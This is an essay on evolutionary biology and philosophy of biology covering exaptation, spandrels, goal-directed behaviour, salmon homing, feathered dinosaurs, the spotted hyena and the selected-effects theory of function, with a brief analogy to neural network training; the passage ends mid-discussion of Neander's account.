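# Exaptation and Apparent Purpose: Whether Goal-Directed Behaviour Can Arise from Unplanned Processes

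## Functions, goals and blind selection

Organisms look as if they were designed for a purpose. Hearts pump blood, eyes form images, and animals work hard to reach particular places. Biologists explain these things by evolution, which nobody planned, and this leaves open how literally to take talk of purpose. The question is whether a process without goals can produce behaviour that really is goal-directed. This is hard to answer partly because many useful traits did not start out in their present roles. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the term "exaptation" for a useful trait that selection did not build for its current function. A similar question arises in machine learning, where engineers train systems whose inner workings nobody wrote.

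Salmon make a convenient case. A Pacific salmon hatches in fresh water, feeds and grows at sea, and then swims back to breed, usually in the river it left. Westley, Dittman and colleagues (2025), in *In and out*, compiled 23 years of tag recoveries from 19 hatchery populations of Chinook salmon in the Columbia River basin. Of roughly 1.07 million recoveries, about 93 per cent came from the river where the hatchery had released the fish, and about 6 per cent from a river the fish had never lived in. (The count leaves out fish caught at sea or on the way.)

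Returning salmon find their river largely by smell. *Imprinting to chemical cues* (1976) describes a field experiment in which biologists exposed young coho salmon to one of two artificial odours, morpholine or phenethyl alcohol, for a month and a half, then released them into Lake Michigan. Eighteen months later they added morpholine to one stream and phenethyl alcohol to another, and monitored 17 other places. Most of the returning fish went to the stream with the odour they had been exposed to. Wild fish seem to learn the route one stretch at a time. Haraldstad, Forseth and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical support for sequential imprinting during downstream migration in Atlantic salmon*, followed 199 returning adults in a Norwegian river where juveniles can bypass one stretch through a power-station tunnel. Adults that had taken the tunnel as juveniles were 18 to 23 percentage points less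 likely to get up that stretch than adults that had swum down it. For the approach from the open sea, the review *Magnetic maps in animal navigation* finds strong circumstantial evidence that salmon remember the magnetic field near the river mouth.

We can explain fairly well how a salmon gets home. The puzzle is that no step in the process that produced salmon was directed at getting them there.

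### Selection without foresight

That process is natural selection. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) quotes perhaps its most common summary, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave in 1970: individuals in a population differ, some of the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in the respects that matter. A single round of this does little, but each round starts from the population that the last one left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out that this repetition may explain adaptation.

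Suppose, with invented numbers, that one fish in a hundred has a slightly stronger tendency to follow a remembered smell, that such fish leave 5 per cent more surviving offspring than the rest, and that their offspring always inherit the tendency. The ratio of these fish to the others then grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation, and after about 190 generations they make up 99 per cent of the population. According to Westley and colleagues, selection appears to favour fish that return to waters suited to their inherited traits, although straying may help when a habitat disappears or a new one opens up. In both cases, selection depends only on how earlier fish fared.

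Biologists call the variation in this process blind. Merlin (2010) reports in *Evolutionary Chance Mutation* that they usually agree that mutations occur by chance with respect to adaptation. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1961) makes the same point about copying errors in DNA in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, writing that whether a given mutation occurs has nothing to do with what the organism or its population needs. The claim is only about independence from need, since mutations have ordinary physical causes and some kinds may be much more common than others. But a salmon population that would benefit from a keener sense of smell does not get more mutations for it as a result. Selection is not random, because it keeps variants that work now. A variant that is slightly harmful today tends to disappear, even if it would be extremely useful in a thousand generations.

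Contingency is a different idea. An outcome is contingent if it depends on accidents of history. Mayr notes that breeders who put separate lines under the same selection pressure repeatedly find that the lines respond at different rates and with different side effects. An example from ecology shows how finely balanced an outcome can be. When experimenters put two species of flour beetle together in sifted flour, one always displaces the other. In hot, humid conditions *Tribolium castaneum* won all 30 trials, and in cool, dry ones *Tribolium confusum* won all 20. At 29 °C and 70 per cent humidity *castaneum* won 55 trials and *confusum* 11, and observers could not predict which would win a given trial. Each result still had causes, and Mayr says that indeterminacy in this sense means only unpredictability.

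Even though variation is blind, selection may well produce the same result every time if the population is large and the same helpful mutation keeps arising.

### Teleology and its troubles

A teleological explanation accounts for a thing by the end it serves, such as saying that salmon swim upstream in order to breed. Aristotle thought such explanations belonged to the study of nature and located the end inside the organism, whose development follows an inner principle of change. William Paley, in *Natural Theology* (1802), attributed the purpose to a benevolent Creator who designed living things for their uses. Immanuel Kant, writing in 1790, held that people cannot help seeing organisms as purposive, but that the purpose is only apparent and reflects the limits of human understanding. Charles Darwin later explained the fit between organisms and their surroundings without a designer. His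 contemporaries disagreed about whether this purged biology of teleology or revived it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), and the dispute continues.

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the adjective "teleonomic" for end-directed systems, so that biologists could describe them without implying that ends act as causes. Hennig points out that the adjective had a very similar use some twenty years earlier. Teleonomy is the apparent purposiveness of organisms, and the term does not imply that evolution itself has a purpose. Mayr adopted the word and sharply distinguished purposive behaviour, such as a bird setting off on migration, from natural selection, which he held is never purposive.

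Mayr's reason was that the bird has a program written in its DNA. Biologists now have doubts about that notion, but his observation that what an animal inherits can be more or less specific still holds. A young cowbird raised in the nest of another species seeks out other cowbirds although it has never seen one. A gosling takes as its parent the first moving thing it can follow. Salmon, like goslings, inherit a capacity to learn, and the smell they learn depends on where they grow up, so the Lake Michigan fish homed to morpholine although none of their ancestors had.

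The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises four reasons Mayr later gave why purposive language remains controversial in biology. Such language seems to invoke a vital force, a special ingredient of life that physics and chemistry leave out. It also seems to require backward causation, because if a salmon swims in order to arrive, an event next month explains what the fish does today. These two implications make it look incompatible with mechanistic explanation. Finally, it seems to attribute minds to things that have none. The encyclopedia adds a fifth objection, that nobody can test claims about purpose.

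Most of this does not apply to the salmon. Memory, smell and muscle produce its swimming, so there is no need to look for a vital force. The salmon's arrival cannot cause the swimming either, because a salmon may head for a natal stream that has since dried up. The causes lie in the fish's past and in the past of its lineage, and Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes separates the two. His example is a warbler that left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes, which act on the individual bird, were the shorter days and the arrival of a cold air mass. The ultimate causes were the lack of insects in winter and the constitution that the species acquired over thousands of generations of selection. All of these explanations can be true together, and none requires a cause to act backwards in time.

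The complaint about testing is harder to dismiss entirely. The Lake Michigan experiment tested what salmon steer by, and its result could have been different, but it is much harder to find out what selection favoured in the remote past. The worry about minds also remains, and dealing with it requires a definition of a goal.

### Function and goal

A trait's function is what it is for. Philosophers disagree about what gives a trait its function. Some look to what selection favoured in the past, and others to how the trait helps maintain the organism, which in turn maintains the trait. On either view, having a function differs from having a goal. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha (2022) observes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Antlers are a static structure, which can't have a goal in the way that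 a behaviour or process can. When a behaviour has a goal, one can usually say that the animal has it too. For example, reaching a warmer place is the goal of the swallow's migration and also of the swallow.

The function of a behaviour is often also its goal. If a bird's dance has the function of attracting mates, calling that its goal as well hardly seems to add anything. But the philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the two can differ, giving the example of freshwater plankton, which change their depth over the course of the day. On Wright's account, their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experiments with artificial lights can establish. The function of the behaviour is to maintain a constant supply of oxygen, which normally varies with sunlight.

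Okasha accepts Wright's point but corrects the biology. Light is the main cue for the plankton's daily movement, but the advantage is probably that they avoid predators, and oxygen is unlikely to have much to do with it. The behaviour still tracks light and gains a benefit that merely goes along with it. Okasha is less convinced by Wright's further suggestion that a function can be a later consequence of the goal. If the behaviour leads to the goal, and the goal leads to some benefit, then reaching the goal also raises fitness, so a biologist can call the goal the function. Which step in such a causal chain counts as the function is partly a matter of convention.

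Hatcheries can separate goal from function in salmon. Haraldstad and colleagues cite tagging studies in which salmon and their relatives returned to the place where people had released them as juveniles rather than to the river of their genetic origin. The fish navigate by what they learned during their outward migration. If the benefit of homing is that a fish breeds where its inherited traits fit, then a transplanted salmon can reach its goal without gaining that benefit.

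### Three kinds of goal talk

People who attribute goals to organisms are not all making the same claim, and Okasha separates three uses of the word.

The broadest sense of "goal-directed" covers any process that tends to reach an end from varied starting points and despite disturbance. Examples include the regulation of water in human blood, a tadpole's growth into a frog, and an insect's flight towards a light. Biologists and philosophers used the term this way in their mid-twentieth-century debate, and it doesn't require a mind. Okasha doubts that these processes have much in common, since knowing how a salmon finds its stream doesn't help us understand how a salamander regrows a limb.

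Researchers in animal cognition usually define goal-directed behaviour more strictly, requiring that the animal act from an inner representation of its goal. An animal can appear to do this while following a simple rule. *Portia* spiders lose sight of their prey during the detours they make when hunting, and they seem to scan the ground beforehand as if planning a route. Experiments show that they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view, which happens to take them round the obstacle. Okasha nonetheless thinks that some animals probably do act from representations, because their brains and ancestry have much in common with those of humans.

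Evolutionary biologists also often treat an organism as if it were trying to maximise its fitness. For example, worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may explain that they want the queen's offspring reared instead. This wording describes the evolutionary function of egg-eating as if it were a choice, and a biologist can use it without believing that bees want anything. Okasha defends treating organisms this way as a useful heuristic, provided that the organism's traits mostly work towards the same end.

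Few would dispute that a homing salmon is goal-directed in the broad sense. It is less clear whether it acts from a representation. Salmon home by smell, but this alone does not show whether their odour memory represents the home stream and guides the whole journey, or only triggers upstream swimming when the smell matches. A biologist can also say that a salmon "wants" to maximise its fitness, by leaving as many descendants as possible, without claiming anything about what goes on in the fish. Because "goal-directed" can express all three claims, evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

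### How a neural network is trained

The word causes the same trouble with neural networks, which also come from a process that nobody steers step by step. A network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, which usually start as random numbers. Engineers choose the general layout, the data or tasks, and a training objective, the score that the learning algorithm adjusts the network to improve. For a language model, the score commonly measures how well the network predicts the next piece of text; in reinforcement learning, it is a reward that depends on how an attempted task turns out. The algorithm runs the network on a batch of examples and computes or estimates, for every weight at once, how a slight change would affect the score. Then it moves all the weights a little in the direction that improves it. If L is the error to reduce and w stands for the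 weights, the simplest version of the step is w_new = w_old − η∇L(w_old), where ∇L collects the slopes of the error with respect to each weight and η sets the size of the step. After many steps the network may do the task well, although no engineer chose the final weights or wrote a goal into them. The algorithm derives each change from the score, so the changes are not blind in the way that mutations are. But each change is based only on how a small step would affect the present score, and two runs that start from different random weights can finish with different networks.

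## Gould and Vrba on traits coopted for a new use

Selection favours a variant only for what it does at the time. A trait that is useful now may therefore have spread for some other reason, or it may have come along with another trait that selection was favouring. Few biologists would deny this, but Gould complained for more than twenty years that they tended to forget it when they studied actual organisms.

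### The spandrels of San Marco

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, illustrated the complaint with St Mark's in Venice, whose central dome rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at right angles, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Mosaicists put an evangelist in the upper part of each spandrel and a man pouring water from a pitcher in the narrow part below. Setting a dome on rounded arches creates these spaces whether or not anyone decorates them, but the pictures fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect made the spaces to hold them.

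Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists often reasoned like this visitor. Such biologists would divide an organism into traits, suggest a use for each, and assume that the trait existed because of that use. If one suggestion failed, they tried another of the same kind. In a study of mountain bluebirds, for example, a biologist named Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked the model and, to a lesser extent, their own mates. By the third time, they hardly attacked their mates at all. Barash explained this as a defence against cuckoldry, which matters less once the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might simply have learned that the model was a dummy. Barash could easily have checked this by showing some males the model for the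 first time after their mates had laid, but he did not.

Gould and Vrba also listed ways in which a trait can arise without selection for it. One is chance. A new mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction *s* has a probability of only about 2*s* of spreading through the population, so one with a 5 per cent advantage has about one chance in ten. Most helpful mutations disappear while they are still rare. Another is linked growth, in which a change in one part of the body alters another. The tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* may have shrunk as a side effect of changes that enlarged the head and hind legs. The animal probably used them, perhaps to get up off the ground, but this would not explain why they became so small.

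Gould and Lewontin objected to the habit of inferring why a trait exists from what it does now. They still regarded natural selection as the most important mechanism of evolution.

### A missing word

Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, blamed part of the trouble on biologists' use of "adaptation" in two senses. George Williams, in an influential 1966 book, reserved the word for traits that selection had built for the role in question. The zoologist Walter Bock applied it to any feature that helps an organism survive and reproduce, whatever the feature's history.

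The two definitions often classify traits the same way, but they differ on the sutures in the skulls of newborn mammals. These gaps between the unfused plates of the skull help the head pass through the birth canal. Darwin noticed that young birds and reptiles have sutures too, although they only have to get out of a broken egg. He concluded that sutures arose from the laws of growth and that mammals later took advantage of them. They are an adaptation for birth under Bock's definition but not under Williams's, and Williams had no other name for them.

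Gould and Vrba kept "adaptation" for Williams's narrower sense and proposed "aptation" for Bock's broader one. They called useful traits that selection had not built for their present use "exaptations." All the traits in their three-row taxonomy count as aptations.

| Process | Character | Usage |
|---|---|---|
| Selection shapes a trait for its present use | Adaptation | Function |
| A trait that selection shaped for one use takes on another | Exaptation | Effect |
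| A trait that selection did not directly shape takes on a use | Exaptation | Effect |

The last column follows Williams too. In this usage, to call something a trait's function is to make a claim about the past, namely that selection built the trait for doing that thing. Selection did not build sutures to make birth easier, so easier birth is only an effect of having them. The word does not mean that the benefit is small. Darwin thought that the sutures might be indispensable to mammals, and Gould and Vrba took the point. (Whether a coopted trait gains a function once selection has kept it for its new use is a separate question, and accounts of function disagree about it.)

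Some of Gould and Vrba's colleagues preferred Bock's definition because it is easier to apply. A biologist can observe what a feature does for an animal today, but the evidence about its origin may be gone. Gould and Vrba replied that biologists could still do every such test under the name of aptation. They added that evolutionary biologists can hardly be indifferent to history, because similar results can come about in different ways.

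### By-products as raw material

The difference between the second and third rows of the table was the point of Gould and Vrba's paper, though the rows look alike. Biologists had long known that an adaptation for one purpose can come to serve another. If every exaptation had started that way, Gould and Vrba wrote, they would have had no reason to write about it, except perhaps to tidy up the terminology. But biologists had no name for a useful trait that had begun as a nonaptation.

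*Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths 1999), a textbook, defines an exaptation as an adaptation for one purpose that now serves a different one. Feathers fit this definition, and so do the ear bones of mammals, which are converted jaw bones. But it omits the part of Gould and Vrba's idea that covers traits that did not originate as adaptations, such as skull sutures, if Darwin was right about them.

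Another case is the pattern of V-shaped lines that many clams and related animals carry in the ridges, colours or mineral structure of their shells. In most species the pattern seems to do nothing. Some of the clams with coloured chevrons live buried in sediment, and others have an outer layer thick enough to hide the colours. But Gould and Lewontin describe a flattened clam whose shell is opaque except for translucent triangles, with algae living inside the clam beneath them. If the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher was right, the pattern comes from the way the shell grows, and in this clam it has gained a use.

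Gould and Vrba also discussed repeated DNA, an example with much larger consequences. Some sequences occur in millions of copies, and those with tens to hundreds of copies make up about a quarter of the genome in both fruit flies and humans. Some biologists argued that the copies exist because evolution needs them. A spare copy of a gene can change into something new while the original goes on doing its job. Gould and Vrba agreed that this had mattered enormously, but a future use cannot explain why the copies are there now. For at least some of this DNA, they preferred the suggestion that certain sequences copy themselves around the genome and accumulate as long as they do the organism no noticeable harm. On that view, the copies begin as nonaptations, and the few that later take on a job are exaptations.

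Gould and Vrba also disliked the word "preadaptation" because it suggests foresight. In 1871 the biologist St George Mivart had challenged Darwin to say what good the beginnings of a useful structure could be, since 5 per cent of a wing will not get an animal off the ground. The usual answer is that the early structure did something else. Biologists who called such a structure a preadaptation had to explain that they did not mean the word literally, and one wrote in 1975 that he could cause "a wave of nausea" among colleagues by using it without an explanation. Taken literally, the word implies that feathers on a running dinosaur were already adapted to flight. Gould and Vrba suggested "preaptation" for a trait that could later become an exaptation but has not yet done so. Biologists can apply the term only in hindsight, because at the time a future wing need not differ from the many structures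 that never become anything else.

Gould and Vrba claimed that "all exaptations originate randomly with respect to their effects". They compared an organism's existing traits with mutations, as a second supply of raw material at a higher level. They used "randomly" in the sense in which mutation is called blind. Selection may have built feathers systematically for warmth, but it did so without regard to flight.

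The wording may still be slightly too strong. Fins that push against water may also work reasonably well against mud, because the two jobs have something in common. Selection for one use may therefore make a particular second use more likely, though nothing aims at it. Gould and Vrba's argument requires only that the second use played no part in producing the trait.

### From insulation to fishing

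Gould and Vrba's main example of an adaptation coopted for a new use is a history of feathers. They took this history from other palaeontologists and used it only to illustrate their terms, without vouching for its accuracy.

In Gould and Vrba's example, selection first favoured feathers because they kept an animal warm. The animal then began to catch insects with its front limbs, and the feathers on those limbs helped, so they were exaptations for this new use. Selection then enlarged the feathers and arranged them along the arm, which made a better net, so their larger size and arrangement were adaptations for catching insects. When the animal's descendants started to fly, the large feathers became exaptations for flight, and selection modified the skeleton, nerves and feathers to suit.

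The chain continues in the black heron of Africa, which flies in the ordinary way but also hunts by standing in shallow water with its wings spread forward like an umbrella. The wings cast a shadow that lets it see small fish. Its wings and feathers do not seem to differ from those of related herons that do not hunt this way. The wings are therefore exaptations for shading the water, while the posture, which appears to have a genetic basis, is an adaptation for fishing.

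Gould and Vrba argued that if anyone found a small running dinosaur that was ancestral to birds and covered in feathers, early feathers would have to count as exaptations for flight. At the time, the oldest known feathers belonged to *Archaeopteryx*, which could probably fly a little, so the fossils could not show whether feathers came before flight.

In 1996 palaeontologists described *Sinosauropteryx*, a small two-legged dinosaur from north-eastern China with short arms and a coat of simple filaments. Many more finds followed, including *Caudipteryx*, which had vaned feathers on arms too short to fly with, and relatives of *Tyrannosaurus* with filaments. In a 1997 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Gould called feathers in small running dinosaurs "the classic case" of a shift in function. Neither *Sinosauropteryx* nor *Caudipteryx* can be the ancestor of birds, since both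 lived millions of years after *Archaeopteryx*. But filaments or feathers occur on several branches of the dinosaur family tree that separated before birds appeared, and the simplest explanation is that these animals inherited them from a common ancestor that could not fly.

Gould and Vrba's prediction has therefore held up well, but it covers only the order of events. Early feathers could have helped with warmth, display or both, and these fossils give no particular support to the idea that they served as an insect net. The result also applies to feathers in general, not to every feature of them. The flight feathers of modern birds have a narrow leading edge and a broad trailing one, which suits them to flying, and selection most likely produced this shape for flight.

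### The spotted hyena

Gould and Vrba used the hyena to illustrate the other source of exaptations, but the example has proved less clear-cut. A female spotted hyena has no external vagina. She urinates, mates and gives birth through a clitoris about as large as the male's penis, and her fused labia look like a scrotum. When two clan members meet, they stand side by side facing opposite ways, lift a hind leg, and sniff and lick each other's genitals for 10 to 15 seconds. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, wrote in 1972 that he could not think of any purpose for the female's anatomy other than this greeting. He suggested that selection had favoured it because it kept the animals together longer, which helped restore social bonds.

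Gould and Vrba proposed instead that female spotted hyenas first acquired male-like genitals as a by-product and only later began to use them in greetings. The females are larger than the males and dominate them. Selection may have favoured this by raising the females' levels of androgens, the group of hormones, including testosterone, that directs male development in mammals. The male-like genitals could then have followed automatically. Some evidence supported this explanation. In 1979 Racey and Skinner had found no difference in blood androgens between male and female spotted hyenas, while in two related species, whose females have ordinary genitals, the females had much lower levels than the males. Gould and Vrba admitted that selection could instead have favoured the genitals, with large size as the by-product. They objected mainly that biologists had speculated about uses for some two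 thousand years before anyone measured the hormones.

A captive colony at Berkeley later made it possible to test the hormonal step. Drea, Weldele and colleagues (1998), in *Androgens and masculinization of genitalia in the spotted hyena (Crocuta crocuta)*, gave pregnant females flutamide, which blocks the androgen receptor, and finasteride, which stops the body from converting testosterone into a more potent form. If androgens in the womb produce the female's unusual anatomy, her daughters should have had something closer to the usual mammalian arrangement. Instead, the daughters still had no external vagina. Their clitoris was shorter and had a wider opening than usual, so they differed from untreated males even more than females normally do. The treated sons had a penis shaped like a hyena's clitoris.

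Evidence about timing agrees with this. Browne, Place and colleagues (2006) report in *Endocrine differentiation of fetal ovaries and testes of the spotted hyena* that the female's anatomy is in place by day 35 of a 110-day pregnancy. In their review *Spotted hyaenas and the sexual spectrum*, Conley, Place and colleagues (2020) report that fetal ovaries show little sign of the enzymes needed to make androgens at day 45, but strong signs by day 65. Cunha, Risbridger and colleagues (2014) drew on 116 animals, including 37 untreated fetuses, and concluded in *Development of the external genitalia* that the organ first forms without androgens in both sexes. Androgens then shape many of its details, and oestrogens shape others.

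So Gould and Vrba's hypothesis appears to be wrong about the organ's basic structure, the part that most needed explaining. Selection for high androgen levels could have altered its proportions, but does not seem to be why females have it. This is awkward for Gould and Vrba because they had offered their hypothesis as an obvious alternative that adaptationists had been unable to see.

It doesn't support Kruuk's explanation, though. Hyenas use the organ in greetings, but that doesn't show whether greetings had anything to do with its origin. The experiments don't settle this either, because they show how the structure develops in an individual, not why the species acquired it. A structure that forms without androgens could be a by-product of something else, or selection could have built it directly by another route. Conley and colleagues report that the treatment made birth easier for the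 daughters and mating impossible for the sons. Androgens in late pregnancy thus seem to harm one sex and provide a necessary benefit to the other, and any future explanation will have to account for both effects.

### Whether everything is an exaptation

Many biologists and philosophers concluded that they could do without the term "exaptation". The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the simplest argument in 1995, and the psychologists Buss, Haselton and colleagues quote it in their 1998 critique, *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*. Dennett argued that if we go back far enough in the history of any organ, its precursor either did something else or did nothing, so "every adaptation is one sort of exaptation or the other". If so, the term cannot distinguish a special class of traits.

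The zoologist Greg Mayer applies the argument to penguins, which descend from flying birds and whose wings an educational video had called exaptations for swimming. In *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form*, Mayer (2015) replies that the bones of a penguin's flipper have become solid, flat and sharp-edged, and that each of these changes is an adaptation that helps it dive. The wing was itself an adaptation of a dinosaur's front leg, which was in turn adapted from something earlier. Mayer prefers the term "sequential adaptation", and is willing to keep "preadaptation" if it is freed from its old association with mutationism, the view that mutation rather than selection directs evolution. He thinks "exaptation" is misleading because it suggests that something other than selection was at work.

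Larson, Stephens and colleagues, in *Exapting Exaptation*, add a practical difficulty. Most traits are under several selective pressures at once, and the balance among them varies by place and over time. Feathers may have helped with warmth and display, then with warmth, display and gliding, and there need not have been a moment when their function switched. Larson and colleagues think this is why the term "exaptation" failed to catch on. In evolutionary biology journals, its use had been falling relative to "adaptation" since 1997.

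Dennett is surely right about the ancestry of organs, but his conclusion depends on sorting whole organs into one class or the other. Gould and Vrba's definitions relate a feature to a use. The same feathers can be an adaptation for warmth and an exaptation for flight, in the way that one person can be both a daughter and an aunt. Likewise, the flattening of a penguin's bones is an adaptation for swimming, even though the basic plan of the limb is not. The 1982 paper already allowed for this. It says that the history of a complex feature will probably mix adaptations, exaptations and "secondary adaptations", which refine a coopted trait for its new role. (Gould and Vrba did not help their readers by describing adaptations and exaptations as partly overlapping sets, when their own table puts a feature in only one row for any given use.)

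This answer works, but it requires biologists to divide a flipper into features and trace each one separately. Gould and Lewontin had warned against this. They noted that a chin looks like a single trait but is the product of two growth fields, so it is a mistake to ask what the chin is for. There may be no correct way to divide a flipper either. Buss and colleagues, who disagree with Dennett, accept that the difference is one of degree and still find it useful. For instance, if feathers began as insulation, that may explain why they have heat-retaining features that do not seem to help with flight.

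### What does the coopting

In the 1997 exchange, the psychologist and linguist Steven Pinker asked of coopted traits, "Co-opted by what?" He used snails as his example. A snail's shell is a tube wound round an axis, which leaves a hollow space in the middle, and a few species brood their eggs there. Pinker argued that they can do so because selection has altered their bodies and nervous systems to use the space. If selection does the coopting, it makes little sense to present spandrels as an alternative to selection.

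Buss and colleagues argue that selection is needed to explain the original adaptation, or the adaptation that had the by-product. It is usually needed to explain later changes too, because feathers good for warmth are unlikely to make a wing until selection has favoured the more aerodynamic ones, along with muscles, eyes and feet to match. In the rare case where a trait needs no alteration, selection still has to keep it in the population, since harmful mutations would otherwise slowly degrade it.

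Gould accepted practically all of this but denied that it affected his point. The hollow in the shell results from the geometry of winding, and thousands of snail species have one without making much use of it. Selection may explain why a few species brood their eggs there, but it does not follow that the hollow arose for brooding. He seems to be right about that. Pinker and Buss and colleagues are also right that a by-product does not turn into a complex working organ by itself. Gould himself said he knew of no scientific mechanism other than selection that could build such "eminently workable design".

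The dispute was sharper over the human mind. Gould and Vrba had already suggested that most of what the brain now does to help people survive is exaptation. By 1991 Gould was listing religion, reading, writing, the fine arts, the norms of commerce and the practices of war among the by-products of a large brain. Buss and colleagues object that many of these do not meet his own definition of exaptation, which requires a contribution to fitness. Reading is also too recent for selection to have coopted anything for it. People did the coopting themselves, using motives and abilities they already had, just as they use their hands to grip tennis racquets. As Pinker remarks, the human talent for finding new uses for things cannot explain human intelligence, because that talent itself needs explaining.

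The critics have the stronger argument on this point, but they also changed the definition. Buss and colleagues require an exaptation to have a biological function, and they describe the result of cooptation as an adaptation with a new function. Gould and Vrba hold that an exaptation has an effect but no function, because selection did not build it for that use. Replacing "effect" with "function" makes exaptation a variety of adaptation, so it naturally looks redundant or seems to need the same kind of proof.

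Buss and colleagues also listed thirty recent findings about humans that came from thinking about adaptation, but could not find one that came from thinking about exaptations or spandrels. That is a fair criticism of a concept Gould had called a crucial tool for psychology. It is weaker as evidence about the traits themselves, because a hypothesis about adaptation can lead a researcher to a real pattern of behaviour without correctly explaining it.

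### Who has to prove what

A further objection is that claims that a trait is a by-product can be just as easy to make up as the just-so stories Gould accused adaptationists of telling. Andrews, Gangestad and Matthews (2003), in *Adaptationism*, argue that anyone who explains a trait as an exaptation, a spandrel or the result of a constraint has to show that adaptationist hypotheses do not explain it better, by stating, testing and rejecting those hypotheses systematically. The reply to 31 commentators, *Adaptationism, exaptationism, and evolutionary behavioral science*, discussed, among other things, what "exaptation" means and whether Gould and Lewontin had been criticising standards of proof or beliefs about nature.

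The demand has considerable merit. The hyena hypothesis was plausible and fitted the hormone measurements of 1979, but it failed when researchers blocked the hormones. Buss and colleagues similarly ask anyone proposing a by-product hypothesis to identify the adaptation that produced the by-product and explain why the two are associated.

As a general rule, though, it puts the burden of proof on one side. Gould and Lewontin had complained that adaptive stories are limited only by the human imagination. A researcher who must first eliminate all of them will never finish. A good case does not always need such a search. Darwin noticed that animals which hatch from eggs also have sutures, which is direct evidence that sutures did not arise to help with live birth. Feathered dinosaurs provide the same kind of evidence about the origin of feathers. It seems more reasonable to ask that each hypothesis,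 adaptive or not, make a prediction that its rivals do not, and then to see which hypotheses survive testing.

Larson and colleagues propose ending the argument by redefining "exaptation". They note that the term has worked well in the history of technology, where inventors often put a device to a new use. Engineers used microwaves from radar equipment to heat food, and carnival performers in Trinidad made drums out of 55-gallon oil containers. In such cases people know what the object was for and decide to use it differently. They would therefore call everything that results from blind selection "adaptation" and reserve "exaptation" for clear, intentional changes of function. That would still include some biology, such as breeding pigs for unusual coat colours.

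The new definition would be easier to apply, but it gives up most of the word's original purpose. Gould and Vrba wanted a term for a change of use that nobody foresaw, and under this proposal feathers would again be called simply adaptations. Biologists would still need a way to say that feathers came before flight. Unplanned changes of use also happen outside biology, as Larson and colleagues acknowledge. Grammatical features of a language can lose their purpose, remain for generations as "junk" and then acquire a new purpose without anybody intending it.

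"Sequential adaptation" would be an adequate term for feathers, ear bones and flippers, which had a use at every stage. It does not cover the hollow in a snail's shell, and Gould and Vrba coined "exaptation" because of cases like that. It is much less certain how common such cases are. Gould and Vrba wrote that nonaptations "must be" the source of most evolutionary flexibility, but they had no count to support this. Finding a trait in animals that could not fly is enough to show that it is an exaptation for flight, but showing that it began as a nonaptation also requires ruling out every earlier use. Fossils seldom allow this, although experiments on cooptation can come closer because the experimenter has a record of the ancestors.

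## The view that a function is what a trait was selected for

Gould and Vrba reserved the word "function" for what a trait was selected to do. Many biologists talk this way. The animal behaviourist Konrad Lorenz wrote that if someone asks what a cat's sharp, curved claws are for, one can answer "to catch mice with". He meant that selection had produced claws of this form because catching mice helped earlier cats survive. Philosophers have developed the idea into the selected-effects account, on which a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. Sterelny and Griffiths described it in 1999 as the orthodox view in the philosophy of biology. García-Valdecasas and Deacon, in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, reject it but call it the most widely accepted of the accounts that define function by origin. If the account is right, biologists can take talk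 of purpose literally, as a claim about a trait's history.

### Wright's two conditions

Most versions of the account descend from a 1973 paper by Wright. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits that paper with changing the direction of the debate, and regards much of the later literature as a refinement of it. Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when two things are true:

(a) X is there because it does Z.

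(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

The first condition separates functions from accidental benefits. People have hearts because hearts pump blood. Noses hold up glasses, but that is not why people have noses. Wright wanted a single analysis for organs and artefacts, so he left natural selection out of the formula and treated it as one way the first condition can be met.

This generality admitted some odd cases. In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who is knocked out by chlorine leaking from a hose before he can mend it. The leak releases gas, and it is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have repaired it. Wright's conditions therefore seem to make releasing gas the function of the leak. Boorse also described a man whose obesity discourages him from exercising, which keeps him obese. The conditions seem to make preventing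 exercise the function of his obesity, which is implausible.

Another difficulty is that a heart has to exist before it can pump, so its pumping cannot explain why it exists. *The Strangeness of Functions* introduces the selected-effects account as a way to solve this problem of backward causation. The solution depends on a distinction Allen, Bekoff and Lauder draw in *Nature's Purposes* between a type of trait and its individual instances. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which kept earlier animals alive long enough to breed, and their offspring inherited the genes for building hearts. Today's hearts therefore exist because earlier hearts pumped, and every cause in this chain comes before its effect.

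Philosophers disagree about whether Wright meant this. He denied that "because X does Z" was short for "because things like X have done Z in the past". Millikan (1989, *In Defense of Proper Functions*) complains that Wright never explained how a fact about the present could cause something to be there now.

### Millikan and Neander

Ruth Millikan made an item's history part of the definition of its function. Roughly, an item has what she calls the proper function F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, if the features it copied from them helped them do F, and if it exists because they did F. This definition excludes Boorse's cases, because the leak is not a copy of earlier leaks that released gas, and the man's obesity lasts without being copied from anything.

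Millikan also allows an item to get its function from the device that made it. A salmon's inherited capacity to learn a smell has the function of bringing the fish home, which it normally does by producing a memory of the home stream. A Lake Michigan salmon's memory of morpholine would therefore have the derived function of guiding the fish to water that smells of morpholine, although none of its ancestors had such a memory.

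Karen Neander's definition covers only organisms. On her account, the function of a part is to do what parts of that type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors, and that caused selection to favour the genes for the part. (Inclusive fitness also counts an organism's effects on the reproduction of its relatives.)

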